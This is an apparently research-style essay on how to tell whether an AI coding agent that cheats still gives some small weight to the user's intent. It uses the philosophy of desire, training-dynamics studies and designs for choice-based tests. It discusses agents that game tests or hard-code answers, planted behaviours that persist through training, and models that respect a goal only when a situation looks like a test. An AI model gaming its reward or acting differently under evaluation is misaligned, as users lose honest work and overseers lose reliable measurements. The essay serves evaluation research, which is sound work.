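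*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that come closer to the disconnected network. One model learned from English and Korean text, and another of the same size learned from English only. The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the measured difference was close to zero. They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialised network given the same imitation training learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

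The bilingual model had evidently kept something useful for Korean that didn't show in its outputs. But Korean is an ability, and a suppressed concern may not behave the same way. The researchers also measured the match on particular collections of text, so it is good evidence that the models have the same record but doesn't prove that they have the same policy.

### Differences that have not shown up

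The blind and weighted networks may have acted alike on every input so far, but the weighted network's file already contains the number 0.01. That number, the other parameters and the program that runs them together determine what the network would do if someone offered it (9.9, 40), even if no one ever does. If the network acts with some randomness, they determine the probability of each action.

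Philosophers have long worried about properties of this kind. A glass that never breaks can still be fragile, which seems to make fragility a fact about an event that never happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), David Armstrong objected to such a property unless something further underlay it. He proposed that the glass's actual structure, together with the laws of nature, makes it true that the glass would break if struck. Philosophers call this structure the causal basis of the disposition. Some doubt that every disposition has one, because an electron's charge doesn't seem to depend on smaller parts. That doubt doesn't apply to networks, because their tendencies all depend on numbers that an engineer can inspect.

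The same reasoning applies to the blind and disconnected networks. Their parameters also determine how each would respond to a specified edit, or to a training run whose data and random draws are specified. So for any network whose parameters are known and fixed, it is wrong to claim that a merely counterfactual difference isn't real.

A more modest version of the claim, which is harder to dismiss, is that a difference may be real and still not matter if it appears only on inputs nobody will ever supply. But nobody can check every input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has 10^50 possible inputs that are just ten pieces long. The inputs that arise also change when a company moves an agent from temperature converters to payroll. The parameters fix the policy but don't include a description of it. An investigator still has to decide whether "R1 plus a little R2" is a good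 account of the policy, and whether a good account is enough for caring.

### A weak desire as a tendency held back

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Someone can want a mango and still stay at home because the shop is too far. One desire is stronger than another if, other things being equal, the agent is disposed to act on the first when it can't satisfy both.

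On this dispositional view, a network that cheats may also have a tendency to respect the user that a stronger tendency keeps from showing. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, argues that conflicting tendencies can coexist. Someone who wants coffee for its taste but also wants to avoid it so they can sleep has two conflicting dispositions, and drinking the coffee doesn't prove that the second was absent.

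The standard example of a mask is bubble wrap around a fragile glass. The wrap interrupts the process that would lead from a blow to a break, but leaves the glass as fragile as before. A fink removes the disposition itself just when it would show, like a sorcerer who hardens the glass whenever something is about to strike it. A network could contain either. In the weighted network, the loss of a whole point of R1 masks the pull of 4 points of R2. Another network might give R2 a weight of 0.01 until a shortcut becomes available and then drop the weight to zero. Such a situation-dependent weight would be a fink.

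Turyn points out in *On dispositional masks* that any account of masks has to distinguish a masked disposition from an absent one. For the toy networks, the tester can remove the mask by offering two options with equal R1. The weighted network then takes whichever has more R2, and the disconnected network takes whichever comes first.

A defender of the disconnected network could also call the zero multiplier a mask, since the network would respect the user if someone raised the multiplier. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan, 2007) gives a reason to reject this. Gandhi would presumably have tried to commit murders if he had come to believe that murder was desirable, but it would be absurd to conclude that he was disposed to murder, because the change in belief would have made him a different sort of person. Raising the multiplier also changes the agent, so the disconnected network has at most a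 disposition to acquire the disposition to respect the user.

Milligan also does not count changes in an agent's beliefs about which actions would help. This looks too strict for this purpose. An agent that would stop as soon as it learned that its edit harmed the user seems already to care and to lack only information.

A mask can also be partial. In one of Turyn's examples, bubble wrap cuts a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10%, and it still masks the glass's fragility even if the glass breaks. But chance alone is not a mask. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has suppressed its disposition to land tails. An agent's few honest runs may therefore also be due to chance. If a masked concern produces them, the share of honest runs should rise as cheating becomes less rewarding.

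Some philosophers avoid appealing to masks by describing the glass more specifically, as disposed to break when dropped without wrapping. Turyn objects that the possible interferers are endless, and that if the laws of nature involve chance, even a complete description of the circumstances won't determine whether the glass breaks. The objection applies less to a network, because its policy assigns a probability to every action on every input. A weight is useful mainly as a short summary of that enormous list of probabilities.

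However, bubble wrap is outside the glass, while R1 and R2 are parts of the same network. The philosopher Sungho Choi denies that an object's own properties can mask or fink its dispositions. Choi imagines an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and another built-in property that would destroy that structure if anything struck the object. Choi concludes that the object isn't fragile. Several philosophers disagree, including Ashwell, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions. Turyn officially takes no side but suggests drunkenness as an internal state that interferes with a person's abilities.

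This dispute matters only for the outvoted network, since the weighted network acts on R2 whenever the exchange is good enough. If Choi is right, the outvoted network has no disposition to respect the user, because another part of it always overrides R2. If Choi is wrong, it may have that disposition, but R1 always masks it.

Other critics attack the link between desire and action. Galen Strawson argued that creatures with no disposition to act could still feel pleasure and displeasure at how things went, and that these creatures would seem to have desires. Milligan defends Strawson by pointing to desires that no action could serve, such as hoping, for a friend's sake, that the friend's theory about a distant planet is true. Ashwell (2014) argues that recent work on dispositions may undermine the metaphysical assumptions behind objections of this general kind. Even if Strawson is right about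 the word "desire", the objection matters less here because the functional definition of caring concerns choices. A hope that can't affect any choice can't explain why an agent cheats or refrains.

The dispositional view may also make it too easy to count as having a desire. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, call it a dogma that desire is motivation, and contrast this with the view that to desire something is to evaluate it positively. They recall Warren Quinn's example of a person who is disposed to switch on every radio in reach but sees nothing good in doing so. Many people would deny that this person wants the radios on. But if computing R2 counts as evaluating, then on the evaluative view the disconnected network would have a desire for the user's good that never affects anything it does, and so would be of no use to someone deciding whether to trust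 it.

On the dispositional view, the network's choices settle the question, as long as they cover a wide range of losses in R1 and gains in R2. Internal measurements are evidence about what the network would choose, just as a scan of a glass is evidence about whether it would break.

### A weak desire as an inner cause

The tendency to act on a desire can change while the desire apparently stays the same. A parent may be less disposed to help a child when sleepy, but doesn't want the child's welfare any less. If the desire is just the tendency to act, it must have weakened, but if it is an inner state that causes the tendency, it can stay equally strong while its influence changes. An investigator has to choose between these two accounts of desire when an agent respects the user under one prompt and cheats under another.

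*In Praise of Desire* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 2014) treats desires in this second way. It describes an intrinsic desire, a desire for something for its own sake, as a brain state that "contingently but commonly" causes impulses to act, and that also causes feelings and affects attention and learning. Schroeder had earlier held that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In humans and many other animals, the dopamine system drives this learning. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, part of the book's evidence is that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages this system, lose motivation.

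According to the theory, good will consists of intrinsic desires for what is right or good, and moral indifference is the lack of good will. Indifference can be enough for blame, even in someone who wishes nobody harm. Moral indifference in this sense comes in degrees, so a person with very little good will is very indifferent. An agent with a weight of 0.01 would count as highly indifferent, although its weight isn't zero.

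Applied literally, the theory has the odd result that a trained network has no desires, because the reward-based learning it identifies with desire ends when training ends and the parameters stop changing. But the theory's distinction between an inner state and the actions it usually helps to cause still applies. In the weighted network, that state is the R2 signal together with its connection to the total. The outvoted network has the same state, so on the causal view it cares a little even though no choice ever reveals it. The disconnected network has the R2 signal without the connection, so the signal causes none of the things that a desire commonly causes and only represents the user's interests.

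On this view, the decisive test is to change the R2 signal and check whether the total changes, regardless of whether the final choice does. Doubling R2 raises an option's total by up to 0.05 in the outvoted network and has no effect in the disconnected one. Editing the signal can't distinguish the disconnected network from one with no R2 signal, so the investigator would also have to read the signal or edit the connection.

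Addiction is a difficult case for a theory that separates a desire from its effects. Addictive drugs stimulate the reward system artificially, so the theory seems to imply that an addict has an enormous desire for the drug and, by comparison, little good will. Yet most people judge a parent who leaves infants in a freezing car to take cocaine somewhat less harshly than one who leaves them there to watch football. Arpaly and Schroeder answer that habit and exaggerated cravings cause much of the addict's behaviour, so the desire is weaker than the behaviour suggests.

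The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is unconvinced, because people can often overcome a mere tic once they notice it, whereas noticing an addiction doesn't weaken it. The answer may still be right, but anyone who says that a desire is weaker or stronger than behaviour indicates needs to measure it independently. Similarly, the claim that a network had a concern that had no chance to affect its behaviour is unsupported until someone locates the concern.

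There may also be no single state to locate. The reviewer suggests that some human desires may lie outside the reward system, in whatever directs self-control. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that conventional training tends to split one concept into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts. If so, a network could have one piece that represents the user's intent when it writes code and another when it answers email. Each could influence the network's actions separately, so an experiment on one would reveal little about the other.

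Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the search for inner goals is misconceived, because networks can pursue the same goal by very different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows how hard it can be to identify a goal from parameters alone, but not that the parameters leave the goal undetermined, since anyone could have found out which task a network had learned by running it on a few examples. The causal view also calls for a test that changes something inside a network, which this experiment didn't do.

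### A weak desire as a useful description

Rajcic and Søgaard's own position belongs to a third group of views, which hold that ascribing a goal to a system means fitting a model to it. The best-known precursor is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that this strategy requires no assumptions about what the system is really like. People use it because it works, as when a chess player asks what the computer wants with a bishop.

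Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They examine a definition from MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it optimises for that goal. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze fits this definition well. But if the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, and searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's route may not reveal whether its goal is this piece, any cheese, an end to hunger or something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that several such interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

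A tester who can't separate honesty from the appearance of honesty has the same problem. But much of the freedom disappears once the investigator has chosen how to score the options, which situations to include and how to count errors. If the weighted network makes 100 choices between (10, 0) and (9, 4), weights of 0 and 0.01 both predict all of them, and an interpreter might reasonably prefer zero because it is simpler. If the network also makes 100 choices between (10, 0) and (9.9, 40), a weight of zero gets half of the 200 choices wrong, while 0.01 gets them all right. Anyone who adopts the same scores and situations will reach the same result.

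The question of which distinctions to draw remains open. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* argues that desires can be strong or weak in several ways, including how often they recur, and that none of these is privileged except for practical purposes. Suppose one agent gives R2 a weight of 0.01 on every input, and another gives it a weight of 0.5 on one input in fifty and zero on the rest. Their average weights are equal. When the alternative is (10, 0), the steady agent always accepts (9.9, 40) and never accepts (9, 4), while the occasional one accepts either offer 2% of the time. Which agent cares less therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison.

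On the interpretive view, the decisive test is prediction in new situations. A small weight belongs in the description if it improves predictions of choices that weren't used to fit it. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations without first deciding what goals they have. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if investigators state their assumptions. An interpreter can describe the blind, disconnected and outvoted networks in the same way if the networks stay fixed, but not if the interpreter has to predict what they will do after retraining.

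### Matching the fact to the decision

On all three views, the weighted network cares a little, and the right choices, interventions or predictions will reveal this. The views differ on networks whose concern never affects their actions. For those networks, an investigator can use the practical question as a guide even while the philosophical one remains open.

A company that will run a network without retraining it needs to know how the network will act on the inputs it gets. The outvoted network is no better than the blind one here, since both treat the user the same way. A company that plans to retrain the network, or to give it tasks with much larger stakes for the user, has a reason to look further. The outvoted network would start acting in the user's interest if its inputs could describe gains of 40 instead of 5, and the disconnected network might do so after only a little training.

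Even someone who cares only about the policy has a use for the internals, because no one can test 10^50 inputs. An investigator who finds a connection from R2 to the total can use it to predict what the network will choose in untested cases. The prediction depends on the same connection operating in those cases, and if Kumar and colleagues are right about how training splits concepts, that needs checking in each kind of task.

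## What the training record makes likely

How likely indifference is after a refusal depends partly on how likely it seemed before the test. Suppose a coding agent refuses to give up 0.1 points of task success for 40 points of respect for the user's intent, as would every indifferent agent and 30% of agents with a small positive weight. If indifference and a small weight seemed equally likely before the test, the probability of indifference rises from 50% to 77%. If indifference started at 10%, it rises only to 27%. An investigator can look to the training record for these starting probabilities.

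### Rewarded but not learned

Rewarding a behavior in training doesn't guarantee that the trained model will give it any weight. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for using the required format. With a common algorithm that divides each group's rewards by their spread, the model used the right format in 76% of test cases. When the researchers left out the division, the model's accuracy on the calls hardly changed, but it never used the right format. The format reward was the same, and the model had used the right format in 5% of cases before training.

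The size of a reward weight can be just as poor a guide. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers short. Cutting the weight on shortness from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on one competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 made a clear difference, apparently because shortness was much easier to learn than correctness. When the researchers gave the shortness reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight steadily increased the number of overlong answers.

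The algorithm can also change how much each task counts. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the spread of a total reward depends on how its components correlate. If two rewards each have a spread of 1, their sum has a spread of 2 when they always rise and fall together, but only 1 when their correlation is −0.5. The same difference in total reward therefore produces an update twice as large in the second case. Tasks in which passing tests conflicts with respecting the user may thus affect the policy out of proportion to their number.

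Even a reward that always scores R2 correctly can teach a network a proxy for R2. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to answer questions from labels that are always right. The agent may learn to give the correct answer or the answer the human engineer would call correct. Both policies are optimal in training and differ only on questions the engineer would get wrong. If reviewers reward a coding agent for respecting users, the agent may likewise learn to value what reviewers approve of.

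### Learned without a reward

A network may still care about something its reward gives no weight. Reinforcement learning starts from a network that has already learned to imitate people, many of whom act on their concern for others. If the pretrained network tends to respect a user's wishes, later training has to remove that tendency before the network becomes indifferent to them.

Training on one behaviour can also bring out another. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies these linked behaviours. In one test, the researchers trained a model to unlearn the linked behaviour, then fine-tuned it on the targeted one. Across three versions of the experiment, the targeted behaviour appeared in 98% to 100% of responses. The linked behaviour appeared in none of the 100 responses per version, though a true rate of 2% or 3% would be hard to rule out. The effect of a training stage therefore depends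 on earlier stages, and a record of the final stage alone can mislead.

### When a consideration never decides a rewarded choice

Suppose training rewards only R1, and a softmax policy that puts weight w on R2 chooses between a cheat that scores 10 on R1 and 0 on R2, and honest work that scores 9 and 4. The log-odds of honest work are (−1 + 4w)/T, where T is the temperature. At T = 1, increasing w from 0 to 0.01 raises the chance of honest work from 26.9% to 27.7%. Honest work scores one point less on R1, so this weight lowers expected reward by 0.008 points per choice, and training pushes the weight down.

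This push weakens as the policy becomes less random. At T = 0.1, the same weight lowers the score by about 0.00002 points per choice, and the push on it is roughly 300 times weaker. A policy that always takes the higher-scoring option loses no points until its weight passes the switching threshold of 0.25. So in this example, training removes small weights mainly while the policy is still fairly random.

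Other tasks can raise the weight w. If honest work scores (10, 4) and the cheat scores (9, 0), a higher w makes the honest option more likely. That option also has more R1, so training raises w even though the reward omits R2. If the two options have the same R2, w doesn't affect the choice and training doesn't push it either way. The direction of the push therefore depends on whether the options with more R1 also tended to have more R2. An investigator who knows only that the reward omitted R2 can't tell whether training raised or lowered w.

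### Weak selection and withering

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that selection hardly acts on very small concerns, so whether a mind has one depends mostly on quirks of how that mind formed. His example is kindness towards weaker beings that is just strong enough to prompt a trivial effort on their behalf.

Christiano adds that a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If a network had 1,000 independent tendencies, each with a 0.1% chance of favouring the user, the chance that at least one did would be 63%, compared with 0.1% if the tendencies were perfectly correlated.

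Weak selection explains only why training wouldn't remove the concern, so the argument also needs something to create it. Pretraining on human writing is a plausible source. The concern must also have reduced reward very little during training. Christiano accepts that a system would eventually stop being kind if it trained for long enough on cases where kindness was a significant liability. Finally, nothing else may remove the concern. This is a real risk, because if a weight of 0.01 barely affects reward, training does little to preserve it.

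One argument for withering comes from *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, which describes an altruist who trains intensively in stacking bricks. It seems fairly unlikely that the training would improve this person's brick-stacking and leave their altruism unchanged. Impulses and habits of attention are part of a person's values as well as their skills, so training that changes the skills will probably disturb the values too. A related argument is that a network can become simpler by losing machinery for situations it never encounters.

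A concern withers only if the parameters behind it also serve skills that training is changing, or if something rewards simplicity. The changes must also add up to a loss of concern. The brick analogy supports the claim that the concern would change, but an altruist who comes back changed may still care about people. Random changes could turn a weight of 0.01 into 0.02 or −0.005, and would almost never leave it at exactly zero.

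Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every step. But with a learning rate of one millionth and a decay setting of 0.1, 10,000 steps would shrink an unused parameter by only 0.1%.

Experiments show that stronger tendencies can last. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) cites studies in which planted behaviours survived several kinds of later training, and others in which content a model had apparently unlearned came back after harmless fine-tuning. In the paper's own experiments, an influence from earlier training could have no visible effect on a network's outputs and still emerge during later updates that no longer involved its source. The influence had persisted in the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps a running average of past updates.

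The bilingual model that relearned Korean quickly fits the same pattern. In the studies of planted behaviours, however, the behaviours were designed to persist. These results make it unsafe to assume that an unused tendency has gone, but they don't show that a small one usually survives.

### The behavioral selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model offers a way to combine these considerations. In this model, many "cognitive patterns", or computations inside the network that affect its actions, jointly produce its decisions. A pattern's influence is how much the probabilities of the network's actions would change across many contexts if someone removed the pattern. Training selects a pattern when the actions it causes give it more influence later.

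One way to measure a pattern's influence is to remove it and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the choice between (10, 0) and (9, 4), at a temperature of 1, removing a weight of 0.01 gives a divergence of about 0.00016, while removing a weight of 0.5 gives 0.46. The larger weight is 50 times the smaller one, but its divergence is nearly 3,000 times as large, so a weak concern can easily be mistaken for none.

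The investigator diagrams what causes what in training to predict which patterns will gain influence. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that rates the agent's work. A policy can earn the maximum reward by pursuing reward directly, or by pursuing some long-term goal and seeking reward because reward keeps the policy in use.

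A mixture of narrower motivations can earn the same maximum reward. One part might favour passing tests, another might favour whatever the reward model scores highly, and a third might apply only when a certain signal appears in the prompt. Respect for the user could be part of the mixture wherever it doesn't reduce reward. But if some tests are wrong, an agent that always put the user's intent first would earn less than one that passed every test, so training would select against a large weight on intent.

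When several mixtures of motivations earn the same reward, their likelihood in the model depends on priors, meaning everything other than reward that makes one mixture more likely than another. Pretraining may favour familiar human motives. Motivations may also be more likely if they take fewer parameters to represent or fewer steps to compute. Some people argue that long-term goals are more likely than reward-focused ones because far more of them would produce well-rewarded behaviour. Critics reply that counting possible goals proves little unless we know which ones neural networks tend to learn.

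The prediction should combine the priors with the reward, much as Bayesian inference combines prior odds with evidence. For a weight too small to change any rewarded choice, the prediction depends almost entirely on the priors, which nobody knows well. The order of training can also matter, because an agent penalized early for a trick may never try it again and so never find that a subtler version would have been rewarded.

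Training can also change an agent's beliefs without changing what it cares about. If an agent loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer, it may come to care less about the user, or it may come to believe, mistakenly, that developers want hard-coded answers. If it has only the mistaken belief, it should stop hard-coding answers once someone convinces it that developers don't want them.

### How often two goals must come apart

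Some experiments control how often the intended goal and a stand-in for it call for different behavior during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agent usually ran past it to the end. If 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often, and it did so more often still at higher percentages.

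Even an agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one, so the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The agent trained only with coins at the end of the level hit the coin somewhat more often than that. A small weight on the coin would produce this result, but seeing the coin might also have altered the agent's path for some other reason.

A second part of the system, the critic, estimated how much reward lay ahead. Its estimates did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. This alone doesn't establish that the system was indifferent to coins, because the critic and the part that chose actions had learned different proxies. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, but the agent ran straight through the wall when the researchers made it passable.

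The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the stand-in there can reduce the agent's reward under the intended goal. They proved that an agent can pursue the stand-in on every level and still count as nearly optimal if distinguishing levels are rare enough. If the reward on each level is between 0 and 1, failing on 0.5% of levels lowers the average by at most 0.005. A training method that stops anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore produce that agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not how likely it is.

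To see when it does happen, the researchers trained agents in three grid worlds:

| Grid world | Intended goal | Stand-in | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

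They tried shares from 0.001% to 10%, along with 0% and 100%, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. At shares smaller than those in the table, the agents often pursued the stand-in competently.

The researchers trained other agents with methods that find the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and use them more often. In the corner world, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, which was given the best possible score for each level, worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried. But when it used an estimate of the best score in the keys world, it did worse than ordinary training. An investigator should therefore ask how the training program chose its tasks, as well as how many distinguishing ones were available.

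These experiments measured whether agents pursued the intended goal over the competing one, so an agent that gave the cheese a small weight could have failed in much the same way as one that gave it none. There are hints of an intermediate case. In the corner world, agents trained on more distinguishing levels reached cheese placed in a wider range of positions, which suggests that an agent can learn the goal for some situations before others, though that comparison used only one trained agent per setting. All these agents learned from scratch, without the human concerns that a language model may pick up in pretraining, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much training a language model needs.

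### Recovering what a run rewarded

Often the reward is itself a network, and even its developers can't list what it favours. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) try to recover that list in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses copies of the model saved at successive points in training. A language model compares the copies' responses and suggests objectives in plain words, such as "increase response length and verbosity". Another language model scores the responses on each suggested objective, and a regression finds the weighted sum of these scores that best matches the actual reward. The method keeps the objective that most reduces the error, then looks for the next one in the responses whose reward the current sum predicts worst.

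To test the result, the researchers trained a new model on the recovered sum, and it earned more than 90% of the actual reward that the original model had earned. Some of these tests used a reward that the researchers had built from three known objectives, each with a weight of one third, so those tests don't show how well the method finds small weights. A sum could also miss an objective that contributes 1% of the reward, and a model trained on it could still earn more than 90%.

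A more relevant test used a publicly available reward model for helpfulness. In one trial, Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.08 to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" and 0.35 to specific and clear advice. In 58.8% of 34 trials, it found at least one objective that a language model judged misaligned. Asking a language model to list the objectives in one go never found a misaligned objective. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives succeeded in 44.1% of trials, which wasn't significantly worse than Obj-Disco.

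The results varied from run to run. Another trial gave a weight of 0.03 to reducing endorsement of illegal or harmful activities, nearly the opposite of the permissiveness found earlier. The regression also doesn't allow negative weights, so a weight of zero may hide the fact that the reward penalizes an objective, unless the method also proposes the opposite objective.

People found the objectives Obj-Disco recovered only moderately convincing. Given example responses and four possible objectives, they picked the matching one 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In another study, people chose which of four models' responses most resembled the original model's, and they picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, more often than any other.

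Chen and colleagues also replaced a harmful objective with its opposite, retrained the model and ran the search ten more times without finding a misaligned objective. If the original incentive had remained and each search still had a 58.8% chance of success, the probability of ten straight failures would have been about 0.00014. This is good evidence against an incentive of the original size, but all ten searches could have missed a weaker one.

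Obj-Disco requires the reward signal and saved copies of the model from training, which outsiders seldom have for a closed model. The weights it recovers also describe what training rewarded, which may differ from what the policy learned.

### What to ask of a training record

An investigator can use the following questions to set the odds of indifference, and should write those odds down before testing:

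- What did the network do about R2 after pretraining, and did any later stage teach or suppress it? An early tendency to act on R2 makes a leftover weight more likely.
- Did the reward score R2 itself, or only something that usually accompanied it, such as a reviewer's approval?
- How often did attempts at the same task differ on R2? If they never did, the reward had no direct way to strengthen or weaken it.
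- When R1 and R2 conflicted, which option earned more, and what were the switching thresholds? Weights well below the lowest threshold probably met little resistance once the policy had settled.
- When they didn't conflict, did the options with more R1 also have more R2? If so, training may have strengthened R2 by accident.
- What share of tasks separated R2 from its likely stand-ins, and did the training program look for such tasks or meet them by chance?
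- How did the algorithm combine and rescale the rewards?
- How much training came after the last task in which R2 mattered, and did it change skills that might share parameters with R2?
- Did developers reject versions of the model that did badly on R2 in tests? This favours models that care about R2, but also models that respect it only when a situation looks like a test.
- Are the saved copies, the reward signal and the optimizer's stored averages available for someone else to examine?

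## Testing by choices: lower the price and measure small shifts

After using the training record to estimate how likely the network is to be indifferent, an investigator can look at what it chooses. Asking the network what it would choose is quicker but reveals little. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well twelve models predicted their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The predictions correlated at 0.04 with what the models did, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation reached 0.24 when models saw the exact test questions, but it was just as high (0.28) when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. They also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

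Choices can also mislead if the setting is wrong. When Blandfort and Pawar measured the same models in newly generated scenarios that resembled the evaluations, the results correlated only 0.14 with the original behaviour. A tester who wants to know how an agent will treat users' code should therefore offer it choices within real coding tasks where possible.

### Four kinds of offer

The coding agent described earlier prefers a cheat that scores 10 on task success (R1) and 0 on respecting the user's intent (R2) to honest work that scores 9 and 4. The tester can reduce, in stages, how much task success the agent gives up by working honestly.

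In the first offer, both solutions pass all the tests and so tie on R1, but only one does what the user asked. In the second, that solution scores slightly lower on R1, for example by failing one test in a thousand. The third keeps this small loss but makes the choice matter more to the user, perhaps by having the function calculate wages for 400 people instead of 4. The tester should also combine these higher stakes with the original loss of a whole point, to catch an agent that treats small differences in R1 as ties. In the fourth, the tester satisfies the competing objective in advance by guaranteeing the agent full marks for the task whatever it does.

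| Honest option offered against (10, 0) | If the agent takes it | If the agent refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie: (10, 4) | It isn't indifferent, but may use R2 only to break ties | w is at most zero, if the tie is exact |
| Tiny cost: (9.99, 4) | w is at least 0.0025, and strict tie-breaking is ruled out | w is at most 0.0025 |
| Larger stakes: (9.99, 400) | w is at least 0.000025, or the agent ignores tiny costs | w is at most 0.000025 |
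| Larger stakes, full cost: (9, 400) | w is at least 0.0025, and the agent isn't just ignoring tiny costs | w is at most 0.0025 |
| R1 satisfied in advance | R1 had probably outweighed R2 | R1 was not what held R2 back |

The bounds on w assume that the agent always takes the option with the higher total and scores the options as the tester does.

Satisfying R1 in advance is useful when the tester can't score the options precisely enough to construct a tie. The guarantee has to make any further points impossible or worthless. If the agent just receives 10 extra points whichever option it chooses, the cheat still scores one point more.

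Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes such guarantees as a safety measure and compares them to feeding people. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, and people who have eaten can attend to other things. To find out how large a guarantee has to be, the post suggests offering a model a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever easily granted outcome it wants most. The tester adjusts the payment until the model picks each option about equally often. The payments have to be real, since a promise won't satisfy a model that expects it to be broken.

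This may be difficult in practice. The post's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two runs, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity plus another $5 for completing the task. In the other, it rejected both options. Redwood Research also warns that satisfying one motive can leave a worse one driving behavior. So if an agent with guaranteed success still ignores the user, a third objective may be responsible.

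The guarantee should tell the agent only that its score is already final. It should leave out the specification, which was mentioned in the sentence that ended cheating in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks.

Each offer should come in a fresh conversation. Ozer and Nti gave seven models a standard questionnaire on whether to take a small sum today or a larger one later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure made the models' measured impatience 2.8 times as high in a fresh conversation, but 12.6 times as high when the sentence followed an earlier set of answers, apparently because the models treated the repeated questions as a request for different answers. A series of ever-better offers in one conversation could make a model switch its choice for the same reason.

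Raising the stakes doesn't always have an orderly effect either. MINT Research had models choose between a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator, and a series of increasingly valuable outcomes. On average, the models' rankings rose consistently with the value only 59.5% of the time. Chance may account for some of the reversals, since with 20 trials at each level, a measured rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Still, a tester should look for a trend across several levels of stakes rather than rely on a single extreme offer.

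### Shifts too small to flip a choice

Language models behave more like softmax policies, for which the log-odds of honest work are

log-odds = (ΔR1 + w·ΔR2)/T

where ΔR1 and ΔR2 are the honest option's scores minus the cheat's, and T is the temperature. Since any positive weight makes honest work more likely when it is better on R2, the tester can look for a small rise in probability without waiting for the choice to flip.

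Suppose w is 0.01, T is 0.1 and ΔR2 is 1. The log-odds rise by 0.01 × 1/0.1 = 0.1. If the agent would otherwise choose honest work half the time, it now does so 52.5% of the time. To find this difference, the tester runs n trials in which the user has something at stake and n in which the user doesn't. The usual standards are a 5% significance level, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and 80% power, which gives an 80% chance of finding an effect of the assumed size. Writing p1 and p2 for the two probabilities, the number of trials needed in each condition is about

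n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/(p2 − p1)²

This is about 6,300 trials per condition. If the agent starts at 1%, the same rise in log-odds brings it only to 1.1%, and the tester needs about 150,000 trials per condition. The next table shows how much the agent gives up in R1 by working honestly and the trials needed at two levels of benefit to the user, with the same weight and temperature.

| Cost in R1 | Chance of honest work with no benefit to the user | Trials per condition, ΔR2 = 1 | Trials per condition, ΔR2 = 10 |
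|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6,300 | 66 |
| 0.46 | 1% | 150,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.0045% | 33 million | 220,000 |

Lowering the penalty from one point to zero thus cuts the number of trials needed by a factor of about 5,000, and raising the benefit tenfold cuts it by a factor of about 100 or more. The tester should also keep the model's sampling temperature above zero, because at zero the model always picks the most likely answer, which hides any shift in probability too small to change its choice.

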